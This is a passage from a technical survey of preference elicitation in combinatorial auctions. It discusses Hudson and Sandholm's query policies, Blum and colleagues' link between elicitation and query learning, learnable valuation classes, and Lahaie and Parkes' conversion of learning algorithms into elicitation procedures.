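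In the experiments, the rank search's ratio fell towards zero with more items, but its advantage shrank with more bidders. One likely reason is that the number of impossible combinations grows faster than the number of real allocations. With four items and two bidders, 16 of the 256 combinations of ranks are allocations that hand out every item. With six bidders, only 1,296 of nearly 17 million are. The plots also understate how many queries the rank search needs, because they count rank queries but leave out the value queries that may follow, which could be just as numerous.

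### Which values are worth asking for

The simplest policy is to choose value queries at random, skipping any that the elicitor has already asked or whose answer it can infer. Hudson and Sandholm proved that this saves something on average whenever a saving is possible. If full revelation takes Q queries and the shortest proof takes q, the expected number is at most

q(Q + 1)/(q + 1).

The derivation treats the queries as balls in a bag, where the red balls are the q queries in the shortest proof. The elicitor draws balls without putting them back and stops after the last red one. On average, the red balls divide the others into q + 1 equal groups, and the elicitor avoids only the group after the last red ball. If the shortest proof takes 32 queries, the expected saving is only about one query in 33, however many bundles there are. The derivation assumes that no other query helps, so the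 real saving could be larger, but in the experiments the elicitor still asked almost every query.

Hudson and Sandholm's improved policy chooses at random among only the bundles that each bidder could still win, meaning those that appear in at least one remaining candidate allocation. Suppose the elicitor has found an allocation worth 100. If bidder 1 would pay at most 60 for some bundle, and the other bidders would pay at most 30 in total for everything else, bidder 1 cannot win that bundle in the optimal allocation, so the policy excludes it from bidder 1's queries. This small change made a large difference. With two bidders and ten items, the policy needed 17% of the queries required for full revelation. The ratio kept falling as they added items, and it stayed level or fell slightly as they added bidders.

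Asking only about winnable bundles can occasionally rule out a useful question. In one of their examples, bidder 2 would pay 100 for everything. Bidder 1 could instead win one of two smaller bundles, S or T, each worth between 0 and 100 to it. Bidder 2 would then pay 50 for the remaining items. Bidder 1 values a larger bundle containing both S and T at 40, but can no longer win it. Asking about this larger bundle would show that neither S nor T is worth more than 40, so giving bidder 1 either one yields a total of at most 90, and bidder 2 should get everything. An elicitor restricted to winnable bundles has to ask about S and T separately.

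Hudson and Sandholm prove that in cases like this the restriction at most doubles the expected number of queries. The increase is much smaller in this example, where an elicitor choosing at random from all three bundles would need 5/3 queries on average, compared with two under the restriction. They found no policy for identifying in advance when an unwinnable bundle was worth asking about.

Choosing winnable bundles at random did much better in the experiments than a seemingly more intelligent policy proposed in the 2001 paper, which was to ask a bidder about the bundle that appears in the most remaining candidates for that bidder. Under that policy, the elicitor asked every query when it broke ties in favour of smaller bundles, and about half of them when it favoured larger ones.

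The number of candidates containing a bundle has little to do with how much a question about it would narrow down the outcome. With three bidders and ten items, a given bidder receives one particular item and nothing else in 512 allocations, but receives all ten items in only one, so the policy starts with small bundles. Learning the values of small bundles raises the lower bounds on the values of larger ones but sets no upper limit on them, so any allocation involving a larger bundle might still be the best.

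With two bidders, each bundle initially appears in exactly one candidate for each bidder, since the other bidder gets everything else. All the counts are therefore equal, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines which question to ask. An elicitor that starts with the smallest bundles asks about the complete set last, and until then it has no upper limit it can use to rule anything out.

Hudson and Sandholm also report that breaking ties at random did slightly worse than favouring larger bundles. This is hard to reconcile with the 17% figure, because with two bidders, breaking these ties at random should be the same as choosing winnable bundles at random.

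An elicitor should usually ask bidders about the complete set of items early, because proving that an outcome is best requires an upper limit on that set's value to every bidder except one who wins everything.

Hudson and Sandholm prove that, with at least two bidders, asking every bidder to value the complete set of items never lengthens the shortest proof by value queries, even when one bidder wins everything. To show that this bidder should win everything, the elicitor may need to prove that the complete set is worth sufficiently more to it than some smaller bundle. A single answer from the bidder can't put the lower bound on the complete set above the upper bound on the smaller bundle, so the elicitor needs a second answer, and one of the two can be the value of the complete set.

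### Comparisons and rough estimates

Hudson and Sandholm also tested a policy that alternates between order queries and value queries. For each order query, the elicitor picks two candidates it can't yet compare and asks one bidder whether it prefers its bundle in the first or the second. For each value query, the elicitor picks one of the winnable bundles at random, as before.

They assumed that an order query costs a tenth as much as a value query. With two bidders and ten items, the average cost fell from 361 to 324, a saving of about 10%. Since the mixed policy alternates between the two types, a cost of 324 corresponds to roughly 295 queries of each type, or about 590 in total, so the saving doesn't come from asking fewer questions. It depends heavily on how easy order queries are for bidders to answer. If the number of questions stayed the same, the saving would disappear once an order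 query cost more than about 22% as much as a value query.

Order queries also help when free disposal doesn't hold and an elicitor using only value queries would have to ask for every value. Comparisons can show how bundles rank against each other, and the elicitor can use these rankings to rule out candidates.

Hudson and Sandholm also introduced the bound-approximation query, which asks a bidder to spend a little more effort tightening its upper or lower bound on a bundle's value. They had in mind bidders that can make a rough estimate quickly but need much longer to be exact. In their simulation, a bidder that spends effort d, from 0 to 1, on a bundle worth v obtains either a lower bound of v√d or an upper bound of v(2 − √d). For a bundle worth 100, the first 0.2 units of effort give a lower bound of about 45 or an upper bound of about 155. Another 0.2 units move these to about 63 or 137,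 so the same effort tightens the bound less each time.

For these queries, the elicitor asks the question whose answer it expects to tighten the bounds most. It assumes that the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the current range and tests ten evenly spaced values. For each one, it calculates what bound the bidder would report and how much that would tighten the bounds on all winnable bundles. An unlimited upper bound would make this calculation meaningless, so the elicitor first asks every bidder for an upper bound on the value of the complete set.

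Finding an exact value this way takes a bidder two units of effort, one for each bound. The table compares the average effort with the effort needed for full revelation, in the same units. All results are for two bidders.

| Questions | Items | Average cost | Cost of full revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of winnable bundles | 10 | 361 | 2,046 |
| Those values and comparisons | 10 | 324 | 2,046 |
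| Approximate bounds | 8 | 230 | 1,020 |
| Approximate bounds and comparisons | 8 | 172 | 1,020 |

Adding comparisons saved 25% with approximate bounds and 10% with exact values. The table doesn't show which type of question takes less effort overall, because the number of items differs and savings tend to grow with the size of the auction. But approximate bounds can save effort even on bundles the elicitor asks about, since the elicitor often settles the outcome while most ranges are still wide.

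The simulation had a loophole because the true value always lay exactly halfway between the two bounds when the same effort was spent on both. An elicitor could therefore work out the value from two rough answers. Hudson and Sandholm repeated the experiment with a different formula for the lower bound, which removed this symmetry, and found little change in the results.

Later auction designs use the same idea. *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020) lets bidders give a range for each bundle's value and asks them to tighten only the ranges relevant to the allocation. In simulations, it achieved the same total value as the earlier design in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), which required exact answers. The earlier design uses learned estimates of the bidders' valuations to decide which values to ask for.

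### Policies that always save something

Choosing value queries at random saves very little, but it is guaranteed to ask fewer than all the queries on average whenever some set short of full revelation would prove an allocation optimal. Hudson and Sandholm (2004), in *Effectiveness of Query Types and Policies for Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a policy with this guarantee a universal revelation reducer. They showed that no deterministic policy can be one.

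Two items and two bidders are enough to see why. The elicitor has six possible value queries, two about the pair AB and four about single items. There are two ways to split the items, and the total value of each split depends on two of the single-item answers. Now imagine an opponent who makes up the answers as the elicitor goes along, using these rules:

- Each bidder values the pair at 9.
- The first answer about each split is 5.
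- For whichever split the elicitor finishes asking about first, the second answer is also 5, so that split is worth 10.
- For the other split, the second answer is 1, so that split is worth 6.

If the elicitor asks its questions in this order, it can't stop until it has asked all six. Until it asks a bidder about the pair, that bidder might value the pair at any amount. Without the last single-item answer, the other split could be worth as much as 5 + 9 = 14, which is more than 10. In a different order, five questions would have been enough. The answer of 1 limits the losing split to 1 + 9 = 10 without a question about its other item, so the first question about that split was unnecessary.

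A deterministic policy always asks the same questions when it gets the same answers. The opponent can therefore work out all its answers in advance and write them down as two ordinary valuations that will make the policy ask every question. This doesn't work against an elicitor that chooses at random, because such an elicitor will sometimes ask the more informative question first.

For the opponent's auction, the formula q(Q + 1)/(q + 1) means that the random policy asks at most 35/6 queries on average, or about 5.8 instead of 6. This guarantee is of little practical use, because the saving is small and the random policy asked almost every query in the experiments. A policy that saves no queries on some auctions may still ask far fewer on the auctions that people actually hold.

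### Limits of the experiments

Hudson and Sandholm could not test on real auctions because the data were not publicly available. Even if they had been, they would have covered only the bundles that bidders chose to bid on. Existing programs for generating test auctions also gave each bidder values for relatively few bundles, which left few questions for an elicitor to avoid. Hudson and Sandholm argued that in many real auctions nearly every bundle is worth something to every bidder. For example, a bidder who doesn't need a spectrum licence can still rent it out or resell it.

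They therefore wrote their own generator. It goes through a bidder's bundles in random order and gives each a random value between the limits that free disposal allows, up to a maximum of 10 million. The resulting values include both complements and substitutes, but they don't reflect any specific reason for wanting the items, such as needing adjacent territories or having to fit a flight schedule.

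The method also makes most bidders value the complete set at close to the maximum, because by the time it reaches that set, it has usually assigned high values to several smaller bundles. In a real auction, a national company might value the complete set far more than a local one would. Real valuations could make elicitation easier or harder, so the 17% figure may not hold beyond this generator. Ten auctions per result is also a small sample for judging a 10% difference, although using the same auctions for every policy makes the comparison fairer.

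*Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Exchanges Using Preference Elicitation*, a 2002 paper by Smith, Sandholm and Simmons, offers some evidence from a different setting, applying elicitation to robots that trade tasks with one another. Working out one bid may mean solving a hard planning problem, so avoiding unnecessary bids is especially valuable. In this setting too, the share of possible bids that had to be evaluated fell as the problems grew.

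Even if the share of values queried falls as items are added, the number of questions can still grow too large. In the ten-item auctions, 361 value queries meant about 180 per bidder, a heavy burden if each took a day of analysis. If the share were still 17% with twenty items, each bidder would face about 178,000 questions. The experiments suggest that the share would be lower with twenty items, but it would have to fall to about 0.02% just to keep the number at 180.

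The elicitor's computation also grows quickly. The bound-based programs stored every candidate allocation separately, which is easy for the 1,024 ways to allocate ten items between two bidders, but five bidders and twenty items give about 95 trillion. In 2002, a run combining approximate bounds and comparisons took more than two days with ten items, so Hudson and Sandholm stopped at nine. Faster computers help, but each extra item multiplies the number of candidates by the number of bidders. Larger auctions would need a way to represent the candidates without listing them.

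The rank search avoids listing every allocation at the start, but a bidder may have to evaluate nearly every bundle to answer a rank query. The bidder could therefore do most of the work of full revelation before the elicitor asks for any value.

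## How eliciting preferences differs from learning them

In Hudson and Sandholm's experiments, the elicitor assumed only free disposal, so it could infer fairly little about other bundles from each answer. An elicitor that knows the general form of a valuation can infer much more. For example, if a bidder's value for a bundle is always the sum of its values for the items, m answers, one for each item, determine its values for all 2^m − 1 bundles. Researchers in query learning, a branch of theoretical computer science, had been studying since the 1980s how to reconstruct an unknown function of a known form by asking questions about it. Blum and colleagues worked out how much of that theory applies to elicitation, which uses many of the same questions for a different aim.

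### Learning a function from questions

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the standard model of learning from queries. The learner knows which class of functions the target belongs to, but not which member it is. In a membership query, the learner names an input and asks whether the target's answer is yes or no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete function and asks whether it is the target. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, an input on which the two functions differ.

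Angluin illustrates this with poker, where the learner is trying to learn the rule that decides whether one hand beats another. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. In an equivalence query, it might propose that a hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The reply would be no, with two hands for which this rule gives the wrong result.

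In exact learning, the learner must find a function that is right on every input. Approximate learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, assumes that inputs come from some probability distribution. It requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

In an auction, the inputs are bundles. Blum and colleagues treat each item as a yes/no feature, so with three items A, B and C, the string 101 stands for the bundle of A and C. The target is a bidder's valuation, and a value query is a membership query whose answer is an amount of money.

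Equivalence queries are much less natural in an auction. The elicitor would have to show a bidder a complete guess at the bidder's valuation and ask the bidder to find a mistake. Angluin doubted that human experts could answer such questions correctly, and suggested testing the proposed function on random examples instead, which makes the learning approximate. If ε and δ are both 1%, 530 random examples can replace the first equivalence query, and each later query takes slightly more.

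The more important difference is that a learner has to recover the function itself, while an elicitor with two bidders only has to find the bundle S that maximises v_1(S) + v_2(M∖S), where M∖S is everything outside S. An elicitor can always learn both valuations exactly and then work out the best division, so elicitation never takes more questions than learning. Blum and colleagues asked when it takes fewer. Their results are mostly about two bidders who answer truthfully, and they assume that the elicitor knows the general form of each valuation.

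Many of these results concern XOR bids, which list bundles of items with their values. Any set of items is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. In the yes/no version, every listed bundle is worth 1, so any set that contains at least one of them satisfies the bidder. Logicians call such a function a monotone DNF formula.

Angluin's algorithm learns these lists using both kinds of query. It starts with an empty list as its guess and asks whether the guess is right. If not, the counterexample is a bundle that satisfies the bidder but not the guess. The learner removes items from this bundle one at a time, asking each time whether the rest would still satisfy the bidder, and puts the item back if not. The remaining bundle is on the list, so the learner adds it to the guess and asks again whether the guess is right. For a list of t bundles, this takes at most t + 1 equivalence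 queries and tm membership queries.

Without counterexamples, the same lists can be extremely hard to learn. Blum and colleagues explain Angluin's proof in terms of shoes. Suppose the items are 50 pairs of shoes. The bidder is satisfied by any complete pair, and also by one hidden bundle that contains a single shoe from each pair, left or right according to a coin flip. Asking about a bundle that contains a pair is useless, because the learner already knows the answer is yes. If a bundle contains no pair, the answer is yes only if it is the hidden bundle. There are 2^50 possible hidden bundles, so the learner needs about 2^49 value queries on average, or 563 trillion.

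### Finding the division without learning the valuations

The elicitor can satisfy two bidders of this kind by giving one pair to the first and the other 49 pairs to the second, without knowing either hidden bundle. Blum and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of value queries is enough whenever each bidder's yes/no list contains at most one bundle of more than two items.

Their proof relies on the fact that if the elicitor knows one bidder's XOR bid, a list of t bundles with a price for each, it needs only t + 1 value queries to the other bidder, whatever that bidder's valuation is. The first bidder should receive either one of its listed bundles or nothing, so the elicitor asks the other bidder what it would pay for the remaining items in each of these t + 1 cases.

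They also found a class of valuations with a much larger gap between elicitation and learning. An "almost-threshold" bidder needs at least s items, and any bundle that large satisfies it except one bundle of exactly s items, which is worth nothing to it. To learn this valuation exactly, the learner has to find the exceptional bundle, and asking about any other bundle of that size rules out only that one. In the worst case, this takes at least C(m, ⌈m/2⌉ − 1) value queries, the number of ways to choose just under half of the m items. For 100 items, that is about 9.9 × 10^28 queries.

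With two almost-threshold bidders, an elicitor can find the best division in 4 + log₂ m value queries, or 11 for 100 items. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find s for bidder 1 by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. This takes up to eight questions for 100 items, including one in case an earlier question happened to be about the exceptional bundle.
2. Pick three bundles of size s and ask bidder 1 about two of them. At most one of the three can be the exception, so the elicitor now knows two bundles, T and T′, that satisfy bidder 1.
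3. Ask bidder 2 about everything outside T. If the answer is yes, give T to bidder 1 and the rest to bidder 2. If it is no, give T′ to bidder 1 and the rest to bidder 2.

A refusal in the last step has two possible explanations, and the elicitor doesn't need to know which is correct. Bidder 2 may need more items than are left, in which case no division can satisfy both bidders and the elicitor can do no better than satisfy bidder 1. Or the items outside T may be bidder 2's exceptional bundle, in which case the items outside T′ will satisfy bidder 2 because they are a different bundle of the same size.

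Almost-threshold bidders are artificial, but they show that elicitation can be easy and learning hard even when a valuation has a short description. Describing one of their valuations only requires identifying one bundle, which takes m bits.

A more realistic class consists of XOR bids, of any amount, on bundles of at most about log₂ m items each. Blum and colleagues have the elicitor flip a coin for each item to decide which of the two bidders gets it, then ask both bidders what they would pay for their shares. The elicitor repeats this many times and keeps the best division.

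With 64 items and bundles of up to six items, the optimal allocation depends on at most 12 items going to the right bidders. The coin flips assign all 12 correctly with a probability of at least 1 in 4,096, so about 19,000 random divisions, or 38,000 value queries, are enough to find an optimal allocation with 99% probability. Learning the valuations could take far more queries, because there are almost 75 million bundles of six items and each bidder might have a separate value for every one.

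This leaves a small chance of missing the optimum. The elicitor can remove it by replacing the coin flips with a fixed list of divisions in which every way of splitting any small group of items appears at least once. The number of divisions is still polynomial in m. The questions don't depend on the answers, so the elicitor could write them in advance. Blum and colleagues asked whether there are natural classes of valuations for which elicitation is easy only if the elicitor adapts its questions to earlier answers. They could construct artificial examples but knew of no natural one.

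If one bidder is additive, meaning that it values each bundle at the sum of its items' values, m value queries and one demand query are enough, however complicated the other bidder's valuation is. Blum and colleagues credit this observation to Nisan. The elicitor asks the additive bidder what each item is worth, then offers the items to the other bidder at those prices. That bidder chooses the bundle S that maximises

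v_1(S) − v_2(S) = v_1(S) + v_2(M∖S) − v_2(M).

The last term is the same for every S, so the bidder's best purchase also gives the best division for both. Suppose bidder 1 from the two-item auction, who values AB at 8, A at 4 and B at 3, is paired with an additive bidder who values A at 2 and B at 5. If the additive bidder's values are used as prices, bidder 1 buys A. The additive bidder gets B, and the total value of 9 is the highest possible.

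For a shopper choosing from shops that sell every item separately, the additive "bidder" is the price list, so the elicitor needs only one demand query, but the shopper must solve the whole problem to answer it.

### A division that stays hidden

Short XOR bids can still make elicitation hard. Blum and colleagues prove this by arranging m = k² items in a grid with k rows and k columns. Any complete row satisfies the first bidder, and any complete column satisfies the second. At this stage of the construction, no division can satisfy both bidders, because every row shares an item with every column.

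We now flip a coin for every item and call the set of items that come up heads H and the rest T. We add H to the first bidder's list and T to the second's. Giving H to the first bidder and T to the second satisfies both, and the elicitor has to find this division. Each list contains only k + 1 bundles, and the elicitor may know everything about them except how the coins fell.

A value query to the row bidder reveals nothing if the bundle contains a complete row, because the answer will be yes. A useful query must leave out at least one item from every row, and so at least k items in total. The answer will then be yes only if the bundle contains all of H, which requires every missing item to have come up tails. This has probability at most 2^−k. The same argument applies to the column bidder, so the elicitor needs at least about 2^k/2 value queries on average. In terms of the number of items,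 m, this is 2^Ω(√m), meaning the exponent grows at least in proportion to √m.

Demand queries with item prices don't avoid the problem. The row bidder wants only one of its bundles, so it answers with the cheapest bundle, or with nothing if even that bundle costs more than it is worth. The elicitor discovers H only if H costs less than every row. In any given row, the items that belong to H cost at least half the price of the whole row with probability at least 1/2. If this happens in two rows, H costs at least as much as the cheaper of them. The elicitor can therefore succeed only if this happens in at most one row, and the probability of that is at most (k + 1)/2^k.

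| Items | Bundles on each list | Queries needed with value queries only | Queries needed with demand queries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | about 510 | about 47 |
| 400 | 21 | about 524,000 | about 25,000 |
| 900 | 31 | about 537 million | about 17 million |

These are lower limits on the average number of queries. They are modest for 100 items, so this construction alone doesn't rule out practical elicitation at that size, but they grow very quickly. The elicitor can satisfy one bidder, and so obtain half the maximum total, by giving either bidder everything, so the only difficulty is satisfying the second bidder too.

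Approximate learning is easy in this auction. Blum and colleagues, in the 2003 conference version of their paper, count a function as approximately correct if it agrees with the target on almost all bundles. By that standard, the learner can ignore H, because H contains about 450 items in the 30-by-30 grid and a random bundle has about a 1 in 2^450 chance of including them all. But the resulting function leaves out the one bundle the elicitor needs. In the 2004 version, they note that approximate learning takes only a polynomial number of queries for any function with a short description, so elicitation can be much harder than approximate learning.

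Blum and colleagues asked whether 2^O(√m) queries are always enough when both bidders have XOR bids of polynomial length, which would match their lower limit. The question appears to be still open, even for yes/no valuations, and progress in learning theory doesn't settle it. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) made the first improvement since 1992 in the time needed to learn a formula with k terms, reducing it from roughly 2^k to roughly 2^√k, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of variables. The algorithm handles general DNF formulas, where a term can require that an item be absent, but it relies on equivalence queries, which an auctioneer could not readily ask. With equivalence queries, Angluin's algorithm already learns the monotone formulas that arise under free disposal. *Tight Bounds on Proper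 Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) gives an algorithm for general DNF formulas of polynomial size, but it also relies on equivalence queries, using roughly 2^√m of them and no membership queries.

Researchers have also answered the paper's question of whether an elicitor loses anything by only raising its prices, as an ascending auction does. Nisan found a two-item auction in which no ascending auction with item prices can determine the optimal allocation, although demand queries can do so easily if the elicitor may also lower its prices. Ascending auctions that price whole bundles can always find the optimum, though they may need exponentially many queries. It was unclear whether they could do this while quoting every bidder the same prices, until Blumrosen and Nisan showed in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* that general valuations require both bundle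 prices and different prices for different bidders.

### When easy elicitation implies easy learning

For some classes of valuation, a fast elicitation procedure would also give a fast learning algorithm. A learner can ask whether its guess, a yes/no valuation, misses any bundle that satisfies the real bidder. Angluin calls this a superset query, and Blum and colleagues show how to answer it by elicitation.

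The learner invents a second bidder, who is satisfied with a bundle exactly when the remaining items would not satisfy g. This bidder's valuation is called the dual of g:

ĝ(S) = 1 − g(M∖S).

The learner then runs the elicitation procedure on the real bidder and the invented one, and itself answers the questions put to the invented bidder. If the procedure finds a division that satisfies both, the real bidder's share is a counterexample, because it satisfies the real bidder but not g. If no division satisfies both, every bundle that satisfies the real bidder also satisfies g. When elicitation takes q value queries, the superset query takes at most q + 2.

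The guess in Angluin's algorithm never includes a bundle that would fail to satisfy the bidder, so it is correct once it misses no bundle that would. The learner can therefore replace each equivalence query with a superset query, and learn a list of t bundles with at most (t + 1)(q + 2) + tm value queries. Because the learner's guesses are incomplete lists, removing bundles from a list must always leave a valuation in the same class. The elicitation procedure must also handle the dual valuations.

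The shoe example shows why this second condition matters. If the guess is "any complete pair", the invented bidder needs at least one shoe from every pair. The real bidder can then receive at most one shoe from each pair, and only the hidden bundle will satisfy it. To satisfy both bidders, the elicitor has to find that bundle among 2^50 possibilities. The same shoe buyer was easy to deal with when the other bidder also wanted a pair, so how hard a valuation is to elicit depends on the other bidder's valuation too.

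The almost-threshold result is consistent with this theorem because the dual of an almost-threshold valuation is not almost-threshold. The dual describes a bidder who will accept any bundle with more than a certain number of items, and also one particular smaller bundle.

### Amounts of money instead of yes or no

Most bidders can do more than say whether a bundle satisfies them. An elicitor can turn any valuation into a yes/no valuation by choosing an amount a and asking whether a bundle is worth at least a. Blum and colleagues show that an elicitor can find the best division efficiently this way when the valuations contain few different amounts.

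Suppose each value is one of r known amounts, and q value queries are enough to elicit the resulting yes/no valuations. For every pair of amounts a and b, the elicitor checks whether some division is worth at least a to bidder 1 and at least b to bidder 2. It then picks the successful division with the highest total. This takes at most (q + 2)r² queries, or 325 if q is 11 and there are five amounts. If the elicitor has to discover the amounts along the way, the limit rises to 2 + 4(q + 2)r², or 1,302 in this example.

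With many different amounts, the yes/no version can be far easier than the original. In Blum and colleagues' example, the m items have publicly known basic values of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(m−1). Each bidder values a bundle at the sum of its items' basic values, plus 1/2 if it is that bidder's one special bundle. A value query reveals the special bundle only if it is about exactly that bundle, so finding the optimal allocation takes 2^m − 1 value queries in the worst case.

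In the yes/no version, m + 1 queries are enough to learn a valuation exactly. The bundles' basic values are distinct whole numbers, so adding 1/2 to one of them doesn't change the order of the bundles. Any minimum amount therefore divides the same ordered list into a lower and an upper part, and the learner only has to find where the division falls.

For 30 items, the difference is between 31 queries and 1,073,741,823. But the extra queries can improve the total only slightly, because any division that hands out all the items has a total of at least 1,073,741,823, and the best possible total is 1 higher. An elicitor willing to accept that loss could hand out all the items without asking anything, although Blum and colleagues warn that the usual payments for encouraging truthful answers no longer work when the allocation is only approximately optimal.

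The difficulty is also specific to value queries, since one demand query can replace more than a billion of them here. The query offers bidder 1 the items at their basic values and asks which bundle it wants. Bidder 1 gains 1/2 from its special bundle and nothing from any other, so it asks for the special bundle. Giving it that bundle and the rest to bidder 2 is optimal, because both bidders can get their special bundles only if bidder 2's is exactly the rest.

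### Valuations that value queries can learn quickly

Zinkevich and colleagues looked for classes of valuations that are simple enough to learn exactly with a polynomial number of value queries but can still represent complements and substitutes. One is the class of read-once formulas, which combine item values using a few operations and mention each item only once. SUM adds its inputs, MAX takes the largest, and ALL adds them if every one is positive and otherwise gives zero.

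Someone planning a single holiday might want a flight and a hotel in the same place. For each destination, the formula takes the MAX of the flights and the MAX of the hotels and joins the two with ALL. It then takes the MAX over all destinations. A flight without a hotel is therefore worth nothing, and a second holiday adds nothing to the value of the first.

When a formula contains only SUM and MAX, the elicitor can learn it by asking for the value of every item and every pair of items. For 30 items, that is 465 questions. Suppose one flight is worth 300, another is worth 200, and a museum pass is worth 50. If the two flights together are worth 300, MAX combines them. If the first flight and the pass together are worth 350, SUM combines them. To work out the whole formula, the elicitor draws a line between any two items that MAX combines. If the lines leave the items in separate groups,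 the outermost operation is SUM and each group is one of its inputs. Otherwise the outermost operation is MAX, and the elicitor finds the groups by drawing lines for SUM instead. It then repeats the process inside each group.

Questions about pairs of items are not enough if the formula contains ALL, because a trip that requires a flight, a hotel and a visa is worth nothing with only two of them. The elicitor therefore first uses an existing algorithm for yes/no formulas to find out which bundles have any value. Once it knows which items depend on one another, it can include the necessary ones in its questions about pairs. The total number of queries is still proportional to m². Zinkevich and colleagues extend the method to operations that count items, such as one for a traveller who values a trip only if it includes at least three nights of entertainment.

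Real preferences are unlikely to fit such a formula perfectly. Zinkevich and colleagues show that a bidder's values can still be estimated if a formula containing only SUM and MAX is always within δ of them. About m²/2 queries produce an estimate that is off by less than 6δ|S| + δ for a bundle of |S| items. If δ is 1, the estimate for a ten-item bundle is off by less than 61. That error may be acceptable if the bundle is worth thousands, but the estimate isn't accurate enough to prove an allocation optimal.

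The restriction to one mention per item matters because allowing even two can make learning take exponentially many value queries. This happens in the shoe example, where a shoe can appear both in its pair and in the hidden bundle.

Toolbox DNF valuations, another easy class, allow items to appear any number of times but add values differently. Each listed bundle is a set of tools needed for some task, and a set of items is worth the total value of all the tasks it makes possible. A pharmaceutical company might value medical patents this way if each medicine requires a certain combination of patents.

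To learn such a valuation, the elicitor starts with the complete set and removes items one at a time, putting an item back only if the value falls to zero without it. The remaining items are the tools for one task. The elicitor then subtracts that task's value from all later answers and repeats these steps until the complete set has no unexplained value left. The number of queries is proportional to tm for t tasks and m items, so ten medicines and 30 patents would take about 300.

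The shoe example becomes easy if values add up in this way. The 50 pairs add up to 50, but the bidder reports a value of 51 for the complete set, so the elicitor knows its list is missing a bundle. It can find that bundle by removing one shoe at a time and checking whether the extra 1 disappears. With an XOR bid, the complete set would be worth 1 with or without the hidden bundle, so its value would not show that a bundle was missing.

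An elicitor may not know which of these forms a bidder's valuation takes. Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, proved that if two classes are each easy to learn, so is their union. The elicitor can run both learning algorithms and, if they produce different valuations, ask about a bundle on which they differ. This works only if at least one of the classes contains the true valuation. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020) instead uses demand queries to recover a list of bids that describes a bidder's demand for substitutes.

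Zinkevich and colleagues' methods learn each bidder's valuation separately and completely. The original idea of selective elicitation was to use one bidder's answers to decide what to ask another, and they acknowledge that their methods don't do this. An elicitor using these methods would keep asking about a bidder's lesser tasks even after it could prove an allocation optimal.

### Few questions but long computations

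An elicitor that knows every valuation still has to compute the best allocation. With two bidders whose valuations are read-once formulas, it can learn both valuations with a number of queries proportional to m². But Zinkevich and colleagues prove that finding an allocation worth more than half the optimal total is then NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every such auction unless P = NP. The elicitor can guarantee half by giving everything to the bidder who values the complete set more.

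The computation is easy if one of the two bidders is additive. The elicitor can work through the other bidder's formula from the innermost operations outwards, finding at each step which items are worth more to that bidder than to the additive one. For ALL, it must also track the best choice that gives each part a positive value, because a part whose items are worth more to the additive bidder may still be necessary for the whole.

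For two bidders with Toolbox DNF valuations, the elicitor can also compute the best allocation in polynomial time. It represents each task as a point and draws a line between two tasks if they belong to different bidders and need the same item. It then chooses the most valuable set of tasks with no lines between them. Standard network flow methods can find this set because every line runs from one bidder's tasks to the other's. This method requires that there be only two bidders. With many bidders, finding the best allocation is NP-hard even if each wants just one bundle and the elicitor already knows which one.

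## Turning a learning algorithm into an elicitation procedure

Many fast learning algorithms rely on equivalence queries, which an auctioneer can't readily put to bidders. In *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, Lahaie and Parkes (2004) take any algorithm that learns a valuation exactly from membership and equivalence queries, and replace each equivalence query with a more natural question, an offer of a bundle at stated prices. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) cites their paper as one of the first to treat elicitation in combinatorial auctions as a learning problem.

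### The conversion

The elicitor runs a separate learning algorithm for each bidder. Each learner keeps a manifest valuation ṽ_i, which is its current estimate of bidder i's true valuation v_i. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run every learner until it needs the answer to an equivalence query or has learned its bidder's valuation exactly. Put its membership queries to the bidder as value queries.
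2. Find the allocation (S_1, …, S_n) that would be best if the manifest valuations were true, along with prices that would support it.
3. Show each bidder its prices and ask whether it is content with S_i or would gain more from another bundle.
4. If every bidder accepts, announce the allocation and stop. If bidder i names a better bundle S′_i, ask what S_i and S′_i are worth to it. At least one answer will differ from the manifest valuation. Give that bundle to the learner as its counterexample, and go back to step 1.

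Step 3 is a demand query with a suggested answer. The prices can differ by bidder and by bundle. If a bidder accepts while others refuse, its learner receives no counterexample and waits for the next round.

When every bidder accepts, the allocation is optimal even if the manifest valuations are wrong about most bundles. The seller's condition for supporting prices depends only on the prices, so errors in the manifest valuations can't affect it. The bidders confirm the other condition using their true valuations.

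A refusal always exposes an error in the estimate. Suppose the elicitor offers bidder i the bundle S at prices p_i, and the bidder names S′ instead. The prices support the allocation under the manifest valuation, so

ṽ_i(S) − p_i(S) ≥ ṽ_i(S′) − p_i(S′).

The bidder's reply means that

v_i(S′) − p_i(S′) > v_i(S) − p_i(S).

Rearranging both gives

v_i(S′) − v_i(S) > p_i(S′) − p_i(S) ≥ ṽ_i(S′) − ṽ_i(S).

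The manifest valuation therefore underestimates the value of S′ relative to S, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, suppose the manifest values of S and S′ are 10 and 4, and their prices are 6 and 1. The bidder should then gain 4 from S and 3 from S′. If the bidder asks for S′, at least one of the two values is wrong. Finding out which may take two value queries.

Every refusal gives some learner a counterexample, and each learner's estimate becomes exact after a limited number of counterexamples. At worst, the elicitor learns all the true valuations, and every bidder then accepts the next offer.

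### Learning an XOR bid

Angluin's method for learning yes/no lists also works for XOR bids of any amount, with a small change. When the learner trims a counterexample S, it puts an item back if removing it lowers the bundle's value. It then lists the remaining bundle T with its value.

T must be one of the bidder's listed bundles. If it weren't, its value would come from a smaller listed bundle inside it, and removing any item of T outside that smaller bundle would leave the value unchanged. But the learner kept an item only if removing it lowered the value. Removing a kept item still lowers the value after the learner has removed others, because those later removals didn't change the value of the bundle with the item and, under free disposal, can't have raised the value of the bundle without it.

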